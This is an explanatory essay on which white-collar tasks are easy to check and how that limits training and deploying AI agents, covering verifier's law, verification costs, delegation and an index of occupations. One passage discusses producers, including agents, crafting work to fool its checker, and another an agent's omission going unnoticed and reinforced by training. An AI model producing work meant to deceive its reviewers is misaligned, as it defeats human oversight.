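# Which white-collar tasks are easy to verify and which resist it

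## What it means to check a piece of office work

Office work, also called white-collar or knowledge work, consists largely of turning information into documents such as ledgers, forecasts, contracts, reports, presentations and letters. Companies now give a growing share of it to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as files, spreadsheets and email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight". This saves labour, but it also means that somebody has to check the finished work.

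Verifying, or checking, a finished piece of work means finding out whether it meets the required standard. A payroll clerk does this by comparing a pay run with the timesheets and the bank debit. The comparison works because the clerk has ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome known independently of the work, and that independence matters. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. By the same reasoning, an agent's assurance that it has double-checked its own figures is weak evidence that they are right.

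Office work is easy to check when people can judge its quality quickly and cheaply, and agree on the judgment. It is hard to check when any one of these conditions fails. A lot of office work, such as a strategy memo, has no correct answer to compare it with. Other work has one that arrives late, such as next year's sales for a sales forecast.

Checking also matters to AI developers, because many of them rely on reinforcement learning, in which they let a model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that score well. A program can often score a mathematical proof or a piece of code. For work with no single right answer, developers may use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a grader marks one by one as met or not met.

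### Four ways a document can fail

The most obvious failure is a false statement. In legal work, Williams (2026) lists fabricated citations, misquoted sources and misstated holdings in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in the New York courts. A reviewer checks for these by finding the source and comparing it with the sentence. Some false statements take more skill to catch than others. Experts reviewing AI-drafted regulatory documents for *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found an onset time given as 11 hours when the correct value was 7, which anyone with the source open can see. They also found false claims that an effect grew with the dose, which a reviewer can catch only if they know how to read the data.

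Auditors distinguish recalculation, which tests whether the arithmetic is right, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently redoes the whole procedure. The distinction matters because a figure can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 101 financial spreadsheet tasks for agents, gives the example of a cost of $100 a day, which comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that spreads the year's $36,500 evenly over twelve months gets $3,041.67 for each. The division is correct, but the monthly figures are wrong. Recalculation would miss the error, and so would a quick read, since the number seems reasonable. To catch it, the reviewer has to go back to the instructions and work out what the agent should have computed.

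An omission is an error in which something is missing but nothing on the page is false. Williams's examples are a binding precedent and a material fact left out of a draft. Auditors have long tested for "existence or occurrence" (did the transactions in the books happen?) separately from "completeness" (are all the transactions in the books?). A reviewer can start testing existence from the document, by picking an entry and looking for the evidence behind it. To test completeness, the reviewer naturally starts with outside records, such as bank statements and delivery notes, and traces them back to the document.

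Reviewers can find some omissions without redoing the work, so Williams slightly overstates the case in concluding that redoing it is the only way. The experts in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* detected no critical regulatory errors in the drafts, but they did find omissions that made the documents unsuitable for submission, including missing group sizes and control-group results. Someone who knows that a study report must give its group sizes can see that they are missing without opening the source, and a checklist helps less experienced reviewers do the same. Neither helps with a fact that nobody knew to expect, so finding that kind of omission does require redoing the work, as Williams concludes.

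Poor judgement of what matters, or of what suits the reader, is the hardest of the four failures to identify. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which classifies agents' failures on accounting work, has labels for a tone that does not fit the audience, length that makes a response considerably harder to read, and certainty that the evidence does not support. Checking for these takes a person who knows the reader and the purpose, and two such people may disagree. Poor judgement can also affect the numbers. For example, Poeltl and colleagues attribute to a lack of professional judgement a comparison of actual gross profit, which included other operating income, with a budget figure that excluded it.

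Spreadsheets are among the easiest office documents to check, but fixed rules can check only a small part of them. Poeltl and colleagues graded each workbook against a rubric drawn from 129 criteria. Fixed rules could reliably settle 20 of them, including whether the final answers were correct. An AI judge, a model that grades another model's output, handled the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear. To keep taste from affecting the grades, the researchers also gave every agent house standards for open conventions, such as whether negative numbers go in parentheses. Once a firm has written down such a convention, checking it doesn't depend on taste.

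### Is checking easier than doing?

Most people assume that checking a piece of work is quicker than doing it. Delegation seems to depend on this, since a manager who needed as long to review a report as to write it would gain little by handing it over. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that whether checking is quicker depends on the task, and gives three kinds of examples.

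A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. With some data-processing scripts the two efforts are about equal, because following someone else's code and confirming that it works takes as long as writing it. With an essay, checking can be the longer job. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. Some claims are worse still. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, and finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. (Wei's "verifier's law" ties the ease of training AI on a task to how verifiable the task is.)

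Checking a sudoku is unlike checking much office work because the puzzle's rules are complete and everyone has them in writing. A finished grid cannot leave out something important or strike the wrong tone, whereas an essay can fail in all four of the ways above.

Preparation can also reduce the effort a check takes. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves a reviewer from reading a program line by line. But the easier check often answers a narrower question. *LLM verification* (2025) classes "does this code pass a specific test?" as easy to verify and "does this code fulfil its specification?" as hard, though both questions can be about the same code.

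John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that checking is not in general easier than doing, and that the common belief that it is rests on a skewed sample. People who hold this belief tend to think of problems such as solving equations or guessing a password, which belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Their examples show only that checking is easier than doing among problems that are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

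Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the belief comes from ordinary life and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. People can tell that software is useful to them even if they couldn't write it. Christiano also thought the counterexample relied on borderline cases. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. Measuring it would take a very precise instrument, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. In the same way, someone who cannot tell whether a program stops can ask for a clearer one.

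Wentworth answered that sending work back fails when the producer is looking for something that will fool the checker, because a fooled checker has no doubts to act on. In Wentworth's view, reviewing papers feels easy because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. Christiano held that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching faults, and that a fault is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth also argued that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that defeat them. Christiano replied that one should look at cases where ground truth exists. For example, anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

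In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that thorough research into any household object will usually show that it is bad in ways the buyer would have paid to avoid but missed, because they did not know what to look at. The discussion below the post adds the example of a company where 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that is launched only once. If the product fails, the worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether that connector was at fault. An obvious objection is that a flawed refrigerator is still better than one the buyer would build at home. Wentworth's examples mostly count against the claim that checking is easy, rather than the separate claim that checking is easier than doing.

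For office documents, each of them seems right about different failures. Christiano's position fits false statements and wrong calculations, where the reviewer can doubt something on the page and look it up. It fits omissions much less well. If a colleague points out that a summary leaves out a cancelled contract, anyone can confirm it in a minute, but the person signing off wants to know that there are no such gaps, and confirming individual gaps never establishes that. The rule of sending back whatever looks doubtful doesn't help either, because a summary with an omission can look sound. An agent can produce such a summary through carelessness, without trying to deceive anyone.

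### One sales export, four documents

In an invented example, a consultancy is reviewing a year of sales for its client, a maker of garden machinery. It gives an agent a 40-page export with 2,000 order lines, many with notes typed by the sales staff. The agent returns a table of sales by region, reconciled with the client's accounts, along with a two-page summary, a ten-slide deck and an email to the client. The accounts show sales of $4.77 million, up from $4.50 million the year before.

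A reviewer can check some properties in seconds. The table's total should match the $4.77 million in the accounts, which exist independently of the agent's work. A calculator confirms the 6% growth given in the summary. Anyone can see whether the deck has ten slides, whether the figures on a chart match the table, and whether the email has the right recipient and attachment. However, the total can match even when rows in the table are wrong. If the agent put a $30,000 order under North instead of South, two rows are wrong but the total is unchanged. A short formula that adds up all 2,000 lines again by region would expose the mistake. *AS 1105* mentions automated procedures that cover every item as a case where auditors might test everything instead of a sample. Somebody has to write the formula first, but after that each new version of the table takes almost no time to check.

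Suppose a note on page 31 records that the largest customer, worth $600,000 a year, will not be renewing. This year's orders are unaffected, so the table still reconciles to the cent. The agent left the note out of the summary. Every sentence in the summary is true, and nothing in the four documents gives a reviewer any reason to turn to page 31. To find the omission, the reviewer has to read the export, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save. Some statements in the summary take just as much work to check. To confirm that late delivery is the most common complaint, for example, the reviewer has to go through all the notes and count. Spot checks help only a little. Auditors may not project results from hand-picked items onto the rest, and a reviewer who looks up the five most surprising figures likewise learns only about those five.

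Other properties become clear only months later. The summary forecasts growth of 5%, which someone can check against the accounts in a year. The deck recommends moving two salespeople to the western region, which is harder to judge even in hindsight. Sales there may rise because of the move, or because of a wet spring and a competitor's price increase, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the two had stayed where they were. The email is hard to judge for the same reason, since the client may renew the consultancy's contract or drop it for reasons unrelated to how the email read.

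Some questions have no agreed standard, such as whether two pages are too long for this client or whether the email is too familiar. The opening slide could show the 6% growth or the departing customer. A partner who has known the client for ten years may choose differently from a manager who arrived in March, and neither could point to a record to support the choice. The consultancy can settle some of these questions by writing a rule, for example that the loss of any customer worth more than a tenth of sales goes on the first slide. Checking the slide against that rule takes seconds once somebody has read page 31.

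## Four views of what limits the automation of office work

People on all sides of this debate accept that a payroll run is easier to check than a strategy memo, but they disagree about what that means for AI agents. Some AI researchers think developers cannot train an agent well on work they cannot score. Others, including the head of a leading AI company, expect developers to find a substitute for the score or manage without one. A group of economists thinks the problem lies in the office rather than the laboratory, because someone there has to check each document before relying on it. Some writers think agents mostly lack something else, such as knowledge of the workplace.

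### Training stops where checking stops

A model may need a great many scored attempts to learn a task through reinforcement learning. Jason Wei generalises from this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Besides linking ease of training to verifiability, verifier's law predicts that AI will solve everything that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls the link proportional, which is loose, since nobody has measured either side of it. But Wei does list five properties that make a task suitable for training:

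- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: a scorer can rank many solutions to the same problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

In the invented consultancy example, the table of sales by region has all five. A formula can score a thousand versions almost instantly and rank them by the share of correct rows. The email to the client has almost none, because its tone is a matter of opinion and the client's response is slow and noisy.

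Wei's explanation is that training adjusts a neural network in small steps, and each step helps more when the score behind it carries more information, so fast and accurate scoring lets a developer take many useful steps. As support, Wei points to the tests that AI researchers use to compare models. Nearly all the popular ones of the past ten years have the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a test without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few tests that could have shown progress in hard-to-check work.

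In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether someone can verify the result, because a model can then practise. To allow practice, a task must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt.

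Karpathy's first two conditions exclude some work that is easy to check. A buyer who negotiates with a supplier knows the price by the end of the meeting but cannot hold the same meeting a thousand times. For work that fails the conditions, Karpathy thought a model could imitate human examples, which is a weaker method, or developers could hope ("fingers crossed") that skills would carry over from other training. He expected slower progress on creative and strategic tasks and on tasks that combine context and common sense, which together make up a good deal of office work.

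Karpathy later added a commercial reason for the lag. In an April 2026 post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Karpathy attributed the rapid progress in coding partly to tests that give a yes or no, and partly to coding's value to business customers, which leads AI companies to assign more staff to it. Interviewed on stage for Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he reduced this to "verifiable" plus "labs care". As an example, he attributed the large improvement in chess play between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to someone at OpenAI having added a large amount of chess data. So if agents turn out to be better at spreadsheets than at memos, the reason may be partly that spreadsheets are easier to check and partly that developers worked harder on them.

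Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, give checkability a place in a model of the whole economy. Firms in the model assign each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. A machine's productivity at a task is

f × D^η

where D is the amount of useful data for that task. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each further batch of data helps less than the one before. The factor f differs from task to task, and on one of the authors' readings it reflects how quickly a task yields data, which may be faster for work that is easy to verify. Small differences in f can matter a lot. If η is one half, a task with half the f of another needs four times as much data to reach the same productivity. If η is one quarter, it needs sixteen times as much.

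The data come from the work itself. Each report an employee writes adds to D, so employees gradually train their own replacements. The paper describes a "cold start" problem for tasks that machines cannot yet do at all. AI companies try to overcome it by paying lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce or label the first examples.

How far automation goes depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. A company that needs both ledgers and contracts cannot make up for missing contracts with extra ledgers. As machines make ledgers cheap, it becomes worthwhile to automate contracts too, and in the long run machines do everything. If tasks substitute for one another very easily, firms may instead keep adding machines where data are already plentiful, and automation can stop partway. But if some data are useful for more than one task, and a chain of these overlaps connects all the tasks,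 automation eventually becomes complete.

With a fixed stock of capital, though, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, as a power law. In the simplest case, the share is inversely proportional to time, so if it took five years to fall to 10%, it would take fifty to fall to 1%. Machines could do the last tasks, but people keep doing them because human labor is still cheaper there.

This is a milder claim than Wei's or Karpathy's. Hard-to-check tasks are automated late, but nothing in the model permanently prevents their automation. Checkability is also only one of several things that f could stand for, and the paper does not measure it.

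*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, disputes the premise that machines will keep needing so much data. It argues that AI systems will first become extremely good at AI research and then invent a way of learning from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Developers could gather that much data on every job in a few months, and the data could be as messy as what people learn from. This would largely remove the slow tail in the model of Farboodi and colleagues. But the argument depends on AI mastering AI research first, so it offers little guidance about the agents that offices use in the meantime.

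### Hard-to-check work can be made checkable, or learned anyway

AI companies are betting that training models on checkable tasks will teach them skills that also work on tasks that are hard to check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes this bet, though he doesn't share it. As he describes it, developers train a model on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of varied settings, and the model learns general habits, such as how to keep making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with those habits could then write a strategy memo even if nobody had ever scored its memos.

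Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended this position in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough statistical regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. On this account, developers train models on many tasks to give them general ability, so the training doesn't need to cover every skill.

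Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to outside shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and the rest to "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" about tasks that are hard to verify. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel.

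Patel objected that verifiability should not matter for a truly general model, since people become good at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." If the bet failed, he thought, models would still do all the verifiable work and much of the rest. Amodei gave no figures for the generalisation, and he runs a company that sells agents. The examples behind the doubt are much more ambitious than a client memo, so he presumably worries less about ordinary office documents.

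Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, largely agrees. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* adds that more work is verifiable than people tend to think, if its parts are considered separately. For example, a strategy memo contains market figures, a cash-flow calculation and quotations from customers, and a developer can score an agent on each. A memo with good parts may still make a bad recommendation. Mowshowitz also concedes that models often do somewhat worse outside the range of their training.

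Karpathy had moved in this direction by the time of his Sequoia Capital interview. When asked what would stay hard to automate, he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, a developer could use a council of AI judges and "probably get something reasonable". Rubrics serve the same purpose.

In the same interview, Karpathy describes an error that such methods could miss. He had an agent build an app in which customers signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so payments from customers who used different addresses for Google and Stripe would not be credited to their accounts. A test with a single address would have passed. Someone has to think of customers with two addresses before any test, judge or rubric can check for the problem.

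In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that office documents will normally arrive with a list of properties that several AI models have checked, such as whether the facts are right and the argument is consistent. Mathematicians and programmers already work like this, using proof checkers and tests. Cunningham's office examples include a tax return checked against each of the tax authority's rules, a legal memo with its citations confirmed, and an insurance decision compared with close precedents. Cunningham also suggests asking an agent for both an answer and a way to verify it.

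This approach works best for checks that people find tedious. A second AI model could read the consultancy's 40-page export in moments, and do so again for every new draft. A line on the list such as "mentions every lost customer worth more than a tenth of sales" would then make a slow check for omissions quick. Cunningham thinks AI models may even be better at reviewing documents than at writing them, in which case checking would keep pace with writing.

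For some work, developers could also wait for the outcome, for example by storing an agent's sales forecasts and scoring them when the accounts come in a year later. Farboodi and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI expects the "entire economy" to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI systems training on recordings of professionals at work. Waiting for outcomes works well for forecasts, because a developer with thousands of them can average out luck. It works less well for advice, such as the recommendation to move two salespeople, because the accounts show only the results of the option the client chose.

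### People cannot check as fast as agents work

A developer can afford to spend a lot on a good grader because a single training run serves millions of users. Offices lack this economy of scale, since someone has to check each month's summary. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build their theory on this recurring cost in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They think that agents will be able to do most measurable work, but that people who can confirm the work is right will be scarce.

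The theory compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate rises with the complexity of the task and falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how something turned out, which is milliseconds for a syntax error in a program and years for a venture capital investment. The delay counts as a cost even when nobody is working, because the person who signed off remains responsible until the result is known. Experience reduces this cost, since an expert can often foresee the result, but experts are also expensive. A reviewer with twice the experience and three times the wage costs one and a half times as much per check. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

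The formula fits a forecast better than it fits a summary. The record of the departing customer was on page 31 from the first day, so checking the summary required no waiting, only hours of reading. The paper acknowledges that checking takes working time, but the formula has no separate term for it and covers it only if "delay" is defined more broadly.

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford a check when the check costs less than its budget for one. Together these two conditions divide all work into four zones:

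| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The consultancy's regional sales table belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone. Its recommendation to move two salespeople belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because it is quick to write but hard to judge even in hindsight. Persuading a late-paying dealer to settle might be artisan work, since it takes a person but the result can be checked on a bank statement. Judging whether the client's founder is ready to hand over the business might be purely tacit. The authors use the zones to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on. Users could check all three in seconds.

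As computing gets cheaper, tasks keep moving into the two upper zones. Nothing comparable lowers the cost to verify. A manager who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred. The cost could also rise, because people gain the experience needed for checking by first doing routine work, which agents are taking over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". A slide in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu 2026), a presentation to a California town hall, gives a 16% relative fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI. Even if AI caused all of that fall, the resulting shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to appear.

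Firms may have good reasons to use agents whose work they cannot afford to check. Suppose an agent saves a firm $200 on each report but a proper check costs $300, so checking every report would cost more than the agent saves. One report in twenty contains an error that does $5,000 of damage, an average of $250 per report. If the firm bore all the damage, it would lose $50 on each unchecked report and would go back to using people. But if the client bears half the damage, the firm gains $75 on each unchecked report, although firm and client together lose $50. These invented numbers illustrate the paper's argument that firms keep the gains from unchecked work while others share the risk. Competition adds to the pressure to skip checks, and so does delay, since the saving appears in this quarter's accounts and the error may not appear for years. The paper therefore recommends liability rules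 that return the damage to the firm that caused it.

They also reject having AI check AI as a remedy. Two models that learned from similar data may miss the same errors, so a second model's approval may add confidence without adding much information. Their theory represents this as a large penalty for correlated errors, but they assume the penalty and don't estimate it. The theory therefore cannot show that Cunningham's checklists would fail. That depends on how often different models miss the same errors.

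### Checking was never the main limit

Managers have never checked most office work in the sense used here. A partner reads a trusted colleague's summary, perhaps looks up one or two surprising figures, and sends it on. The partner relies on the colleague's record and on knowing that a serious mistake would embarrass the colleague. If offices have always worked this way with people, the effort of checking everything may be a poor guide to what they can hand to agents.

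Cunningham offers a simple model of how readers use an author's reputation when they cannot observe a document's quality directly. They see only a mixture of quality and polish. Polish used to be a useful hint, because careful authors tended to produce both. Once AI makes polish easy for everyone, it stops being informative, and readers put more weight on who the author is. If AI also makes quality easier to observe, that has the opposite effect. Cunningham expects reputation to matter less for properties that readers can judge for themselves, such as clarity, and more for claims about the outside world that are hard to test.

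Agents could also build reputations, in one respect more easily than people. As Patel pointed out to Amodei, an employer can hire any number of copies of a model it has already vetted, whereas every new human employee is a risk. But a good record is useful only if future work resembles past work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, see a weakness here. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), they want developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

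The difference matters for spot checks. Two agents may each get nine reports in ten right. If one of them always fails on reports that involve foreign currency, a manager can learn this and do those reports by hand. If the other fails at random, the manager cannot tell which reports to check, and can infer little about the next report from a sample without errors. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment counts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement labour gradually, over several decades or longer.

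Patel expects slow progress for a different reason: agents don't learn on the job. In a 2025 essay, Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. The best models could already tidy up podcast transcripts, but Patel still paid a person to do it because the person learned what Patel liked. In the interview with Amodei, Patel made the same point about picking the best clips from an episode. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job, but unlike a human editor, it wouldn't get better over the following months from Patel's feedback. Patel can easily judge the clips, so this is a case where an agent falls short on work that its employer can check.

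Amodei replied that a model can pick up much of this by reading. It could go through an editor's past choices, earlier episodes and the audience's comments, just as a coding agent reads a company's code before changing it. Patel answered that programmers are unusual because so much of what they know is written down in the code. Few other offices keep such a record. The consultancy's partner knows that the client dislikes long emails, but that may not be written down anywhere. Amodei thought there was a good chance that developers would also solve learning on the job within a year or two, and that models could do most of the work without it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel on the importance of learning on the job.

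Patel (2025) also argued that the AI companies' spending undercuts their optimism. The companies pay for training tasks that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel's argument is that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such things by themselves, and that human-like agents are not close if they won't. Amodei's description of the tasks as a way to produce general learners weakens this argument.

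In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, but agents were slow to improve at using websites. Patel thinks one reason is that developers cannot send a thousand agents through the same real checkout, so they have to build copies of the sites first. Nobody can build a copy of a court case or an election campaign. Grindability is close to what Karpathy meant by resettable and efficient. Patel differs mainly in claiming that the most valuable information turns up only after deployment, in the particular organisation where the agent works.

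Patel expects this to change, perhaps by the end of 2027. An agent would work alongside someone for a week, and the person would then give it a thumbs up or down. If the rating was positive, the developer would train what the agent had learned back into the underlying model. The rating is only reliable if the person checks the agent's work. A manager who never opened page 31 would not notice that the agent's summary left out the departing customer. The manager would approve the week's work, and training would reinforce the omission.

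### Where the views part

Several of these positions can be true together, and Karpathy has held versions of three of them. In October 2025 remarks collected by Willison, he said that agents could not yet replace an employee, partly because they don't remember what people tell them. He expected fixing such problems to take about a decade. His essay on verifiability followed a month later, and the council of AI judges the next spring. Evidence can help mainly on four points where the positions lead to different expectations.

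Wei's argument and Karpathy's essay imply that agents should do clearly worse on hard-to-check work than on easy-to-check work of similar difficulty. Amodei's account implies a small gap that shrinks as training broadens. Patel would expect trouble wherever a job depends on local knowledge, even if the job has a clear right answer. Comparing performance on the two kinds of work is difficult because someone has to check the hard-to-check work. A grader who overlooks omissions will score agents too highly on the documents where omissions matter most, which will make the gap look smaller than it is.

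The dispute over substitute graders depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AI models each miss one omission in five. If they miss them independently, all three will overlook the same omission less than once in a hundred cases, and Cunningham's checklist is worth having. If they all miss the same ones, the second and third models add nothing, and one omission in five still gets past all three. A grader can also be good enough for training but too weak for approving a particular document, because a developer can average over many noisy scores and a client has only one report.

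Catalini and colleagues treat human checking as scarce but reliable. In their theory, an experienced person with enough time can establish whether the work is right, and the obstacle is the cost of checking. If careful reviewers miss a large share of errors even when they have the time, paying for more review will help less than the theory implies. It would also mean that many errors in office employees' own work have been going undetected, which would support those who say that perfect checking was never the standard.

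Whether checking uses up the time that agents save depends on how much checking an office insists on. A manager who rereads every source behind an agent's summary may save nothing, while one who trusts the agent like a colleague will save nearly all the time that writing the summary used to take. That saving is real only if the agent deserves as much trust as the colleague did.

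## Which office tasks are easy to check and which are hard

The RL Feasibility Index is the closest thing to a ranking of all work by how easy it is to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built it in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* to estimate how exposed each US occupation is to automation through reinforcement learning (RL). The index rates each task by how feasible it would be to build a training environment for it, meaning software in which a model can attempt the task many times and receive a score. A developer can score attempts only by telling good work from bad, so the index is also a rough measure of how easy tasks are to check. It quantifies the kind of argument that Wei and Karpathy made in general terms.

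### Scoring 17,951 tasks

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes each job in short statements such as "prepare reports". The database holds 18,797 of these statements, but 846 lack a valid rating of the task's importance to the job, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026). That leaves 17,951 statements across 894 occupations.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had an AI model score the tasks. In the revised version of their paper, they used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received the job title, the task and a long rubric. The model first gave a zero to any task that requires substantial physical interaction with the world, regardless of its other merits, because training environments exist in software. About 44% of tasks scored zero for this reason.

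The model then scored each of the 10,045 remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a short justification before each score. High scores mean the task is well suited to training.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification method | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Environment simulability | A developer can copy the setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
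| State observability | All the relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Task variability | Every instance looks alike and needs little breadth of knowledge | 4.4 |
| Sequential decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback density | Feedback comes often and concerns single steps | 5.9 |
| Tool accessibility | An agent can work through text commands instead of a graphical screen | 6.6 |
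| Output tangibility | The work leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

If S̄ is the average of a task's eight scores, its place on the index is

(S̄ − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

so a task with all ones gets 0 and a task with all tens gets 100. The averages in the table give an S̄ of about 5.7 and an index of 52. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance. The zeros for physical tasks count too, which means that an office job loses points for every errand it includes.

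The verification scale runs from 1, where judging the work "requires rare experts who disagree; no inspectable artifact", to 10, a "fully deterministic programmatic check". These ends are close to what "hard to check" and "easy to check" mean in an office, since they cover both how much effort a judgment takes and whether people agree on it. Under the rubric, the model also had to count methods that developers could plausibly have within five years, including AI judges and ways to break subjective work down into criteria. The scores therefore assume that these substitute graders will work, which is disputed. Someone who doubts that AI judges will work well should expect the true average for verification to be lower than 5.2.

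One objection to weighting the dimensions equally is that a task with a 1 for verification and a 10 for everything else would get 87.5, although nobody could tell whether an attempt at it had succeeded. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by saying that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not verified. But if either defect is enough to prevent training, that is a reason to use the lowest score instead of the average. Such lopsided tasks should be rare, because seven of the eight dimensions, all but tool accessibility, tend to rise and fall together.

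### The jobs at each end

Data entry keyers and proofreaders score 76, payroll clerks 75 and tax preparers 71, against an average of 29 for all occupations. People in these jobs mostly work from material that already determines the correct result. Keyers have the paper form, payroll clerks have the timesheets, and tax preparers have the client's records and the tax code, which covers most cases if not all.

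Chief executives, editors and writers score low among people whose work is mostly digital. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs* (2026), a summary of the paper's first version, attributes the low scores of chief executives and creative workers to unpredictable environments. For editors, the lack of an agreed standard seems at least as important. A proofreader compares a manuscript with a style guide, but an editor decides whether a chapter belongs in it, and another good editor might decide differently.

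The averages by dimension show the same difficulty across digital work. Task variability and verification score lowest, while output tangibility is among the highest. Most office tasks produce a readable document, but reading it is often not enough to tell whether the work is good.

Scores peak at mid-level seniority. In the first version of the paper, they rose from 33.6 for entry-level positions to 36.7 for mid-level ones, then fell to 26.8 for executives. Scores in the revised version also peak in the middle and are lowest at the top. The lower entry-level score probably has little to do with checking, since many entry-level jobs are physical and physical tasks score zero. The decline towards the top is more relevant to offices, because executives do little manual work and still score lowest.

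In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two of Anthropic's Claude models rate 18,796 tasks from the same database, O\*NET, by how much of each a publicly available agent could take over in October 2026. Clerical jobs, including proofreading, payroll and accounting support, again ranked near the top. But the models rated only 2.4% of all tasks as fully delegable, meaning that a person just assigns the task and accepts the result. They rated 48% as partially delegable, meaning that an agent does substantial parts but a person still has to carry out an essential step, or review and correct the work before using it.

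The share of work that can be fully delegated varies widely, even between jobs that look equally clerical. All of a payroll clerk's tasks can be at least partly delegated, but only 16% of the job can be fully delegated, compared with 68% for coding and proofreading clerks. For managers, 82% of the work can be at least partly delegated but almost none of it fully, because the models left the decision to a person. Full delegation is most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a person about twelve minutes. Longer tasks tend to include several steps, and if any step needs judgement or a signature, the whole task can't be fully delegated.

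A group led by one of the authors also rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group rated 50 of them fully delegable, but the models had rated 42 of those 50 only partly delegable. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño trace almost all of this disagreement to whether a person still needs to check the result. Even when both ratings had an agent carrying out most of the task, the people were often more willing to leave the result unchecked.

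### The same task in two jobs

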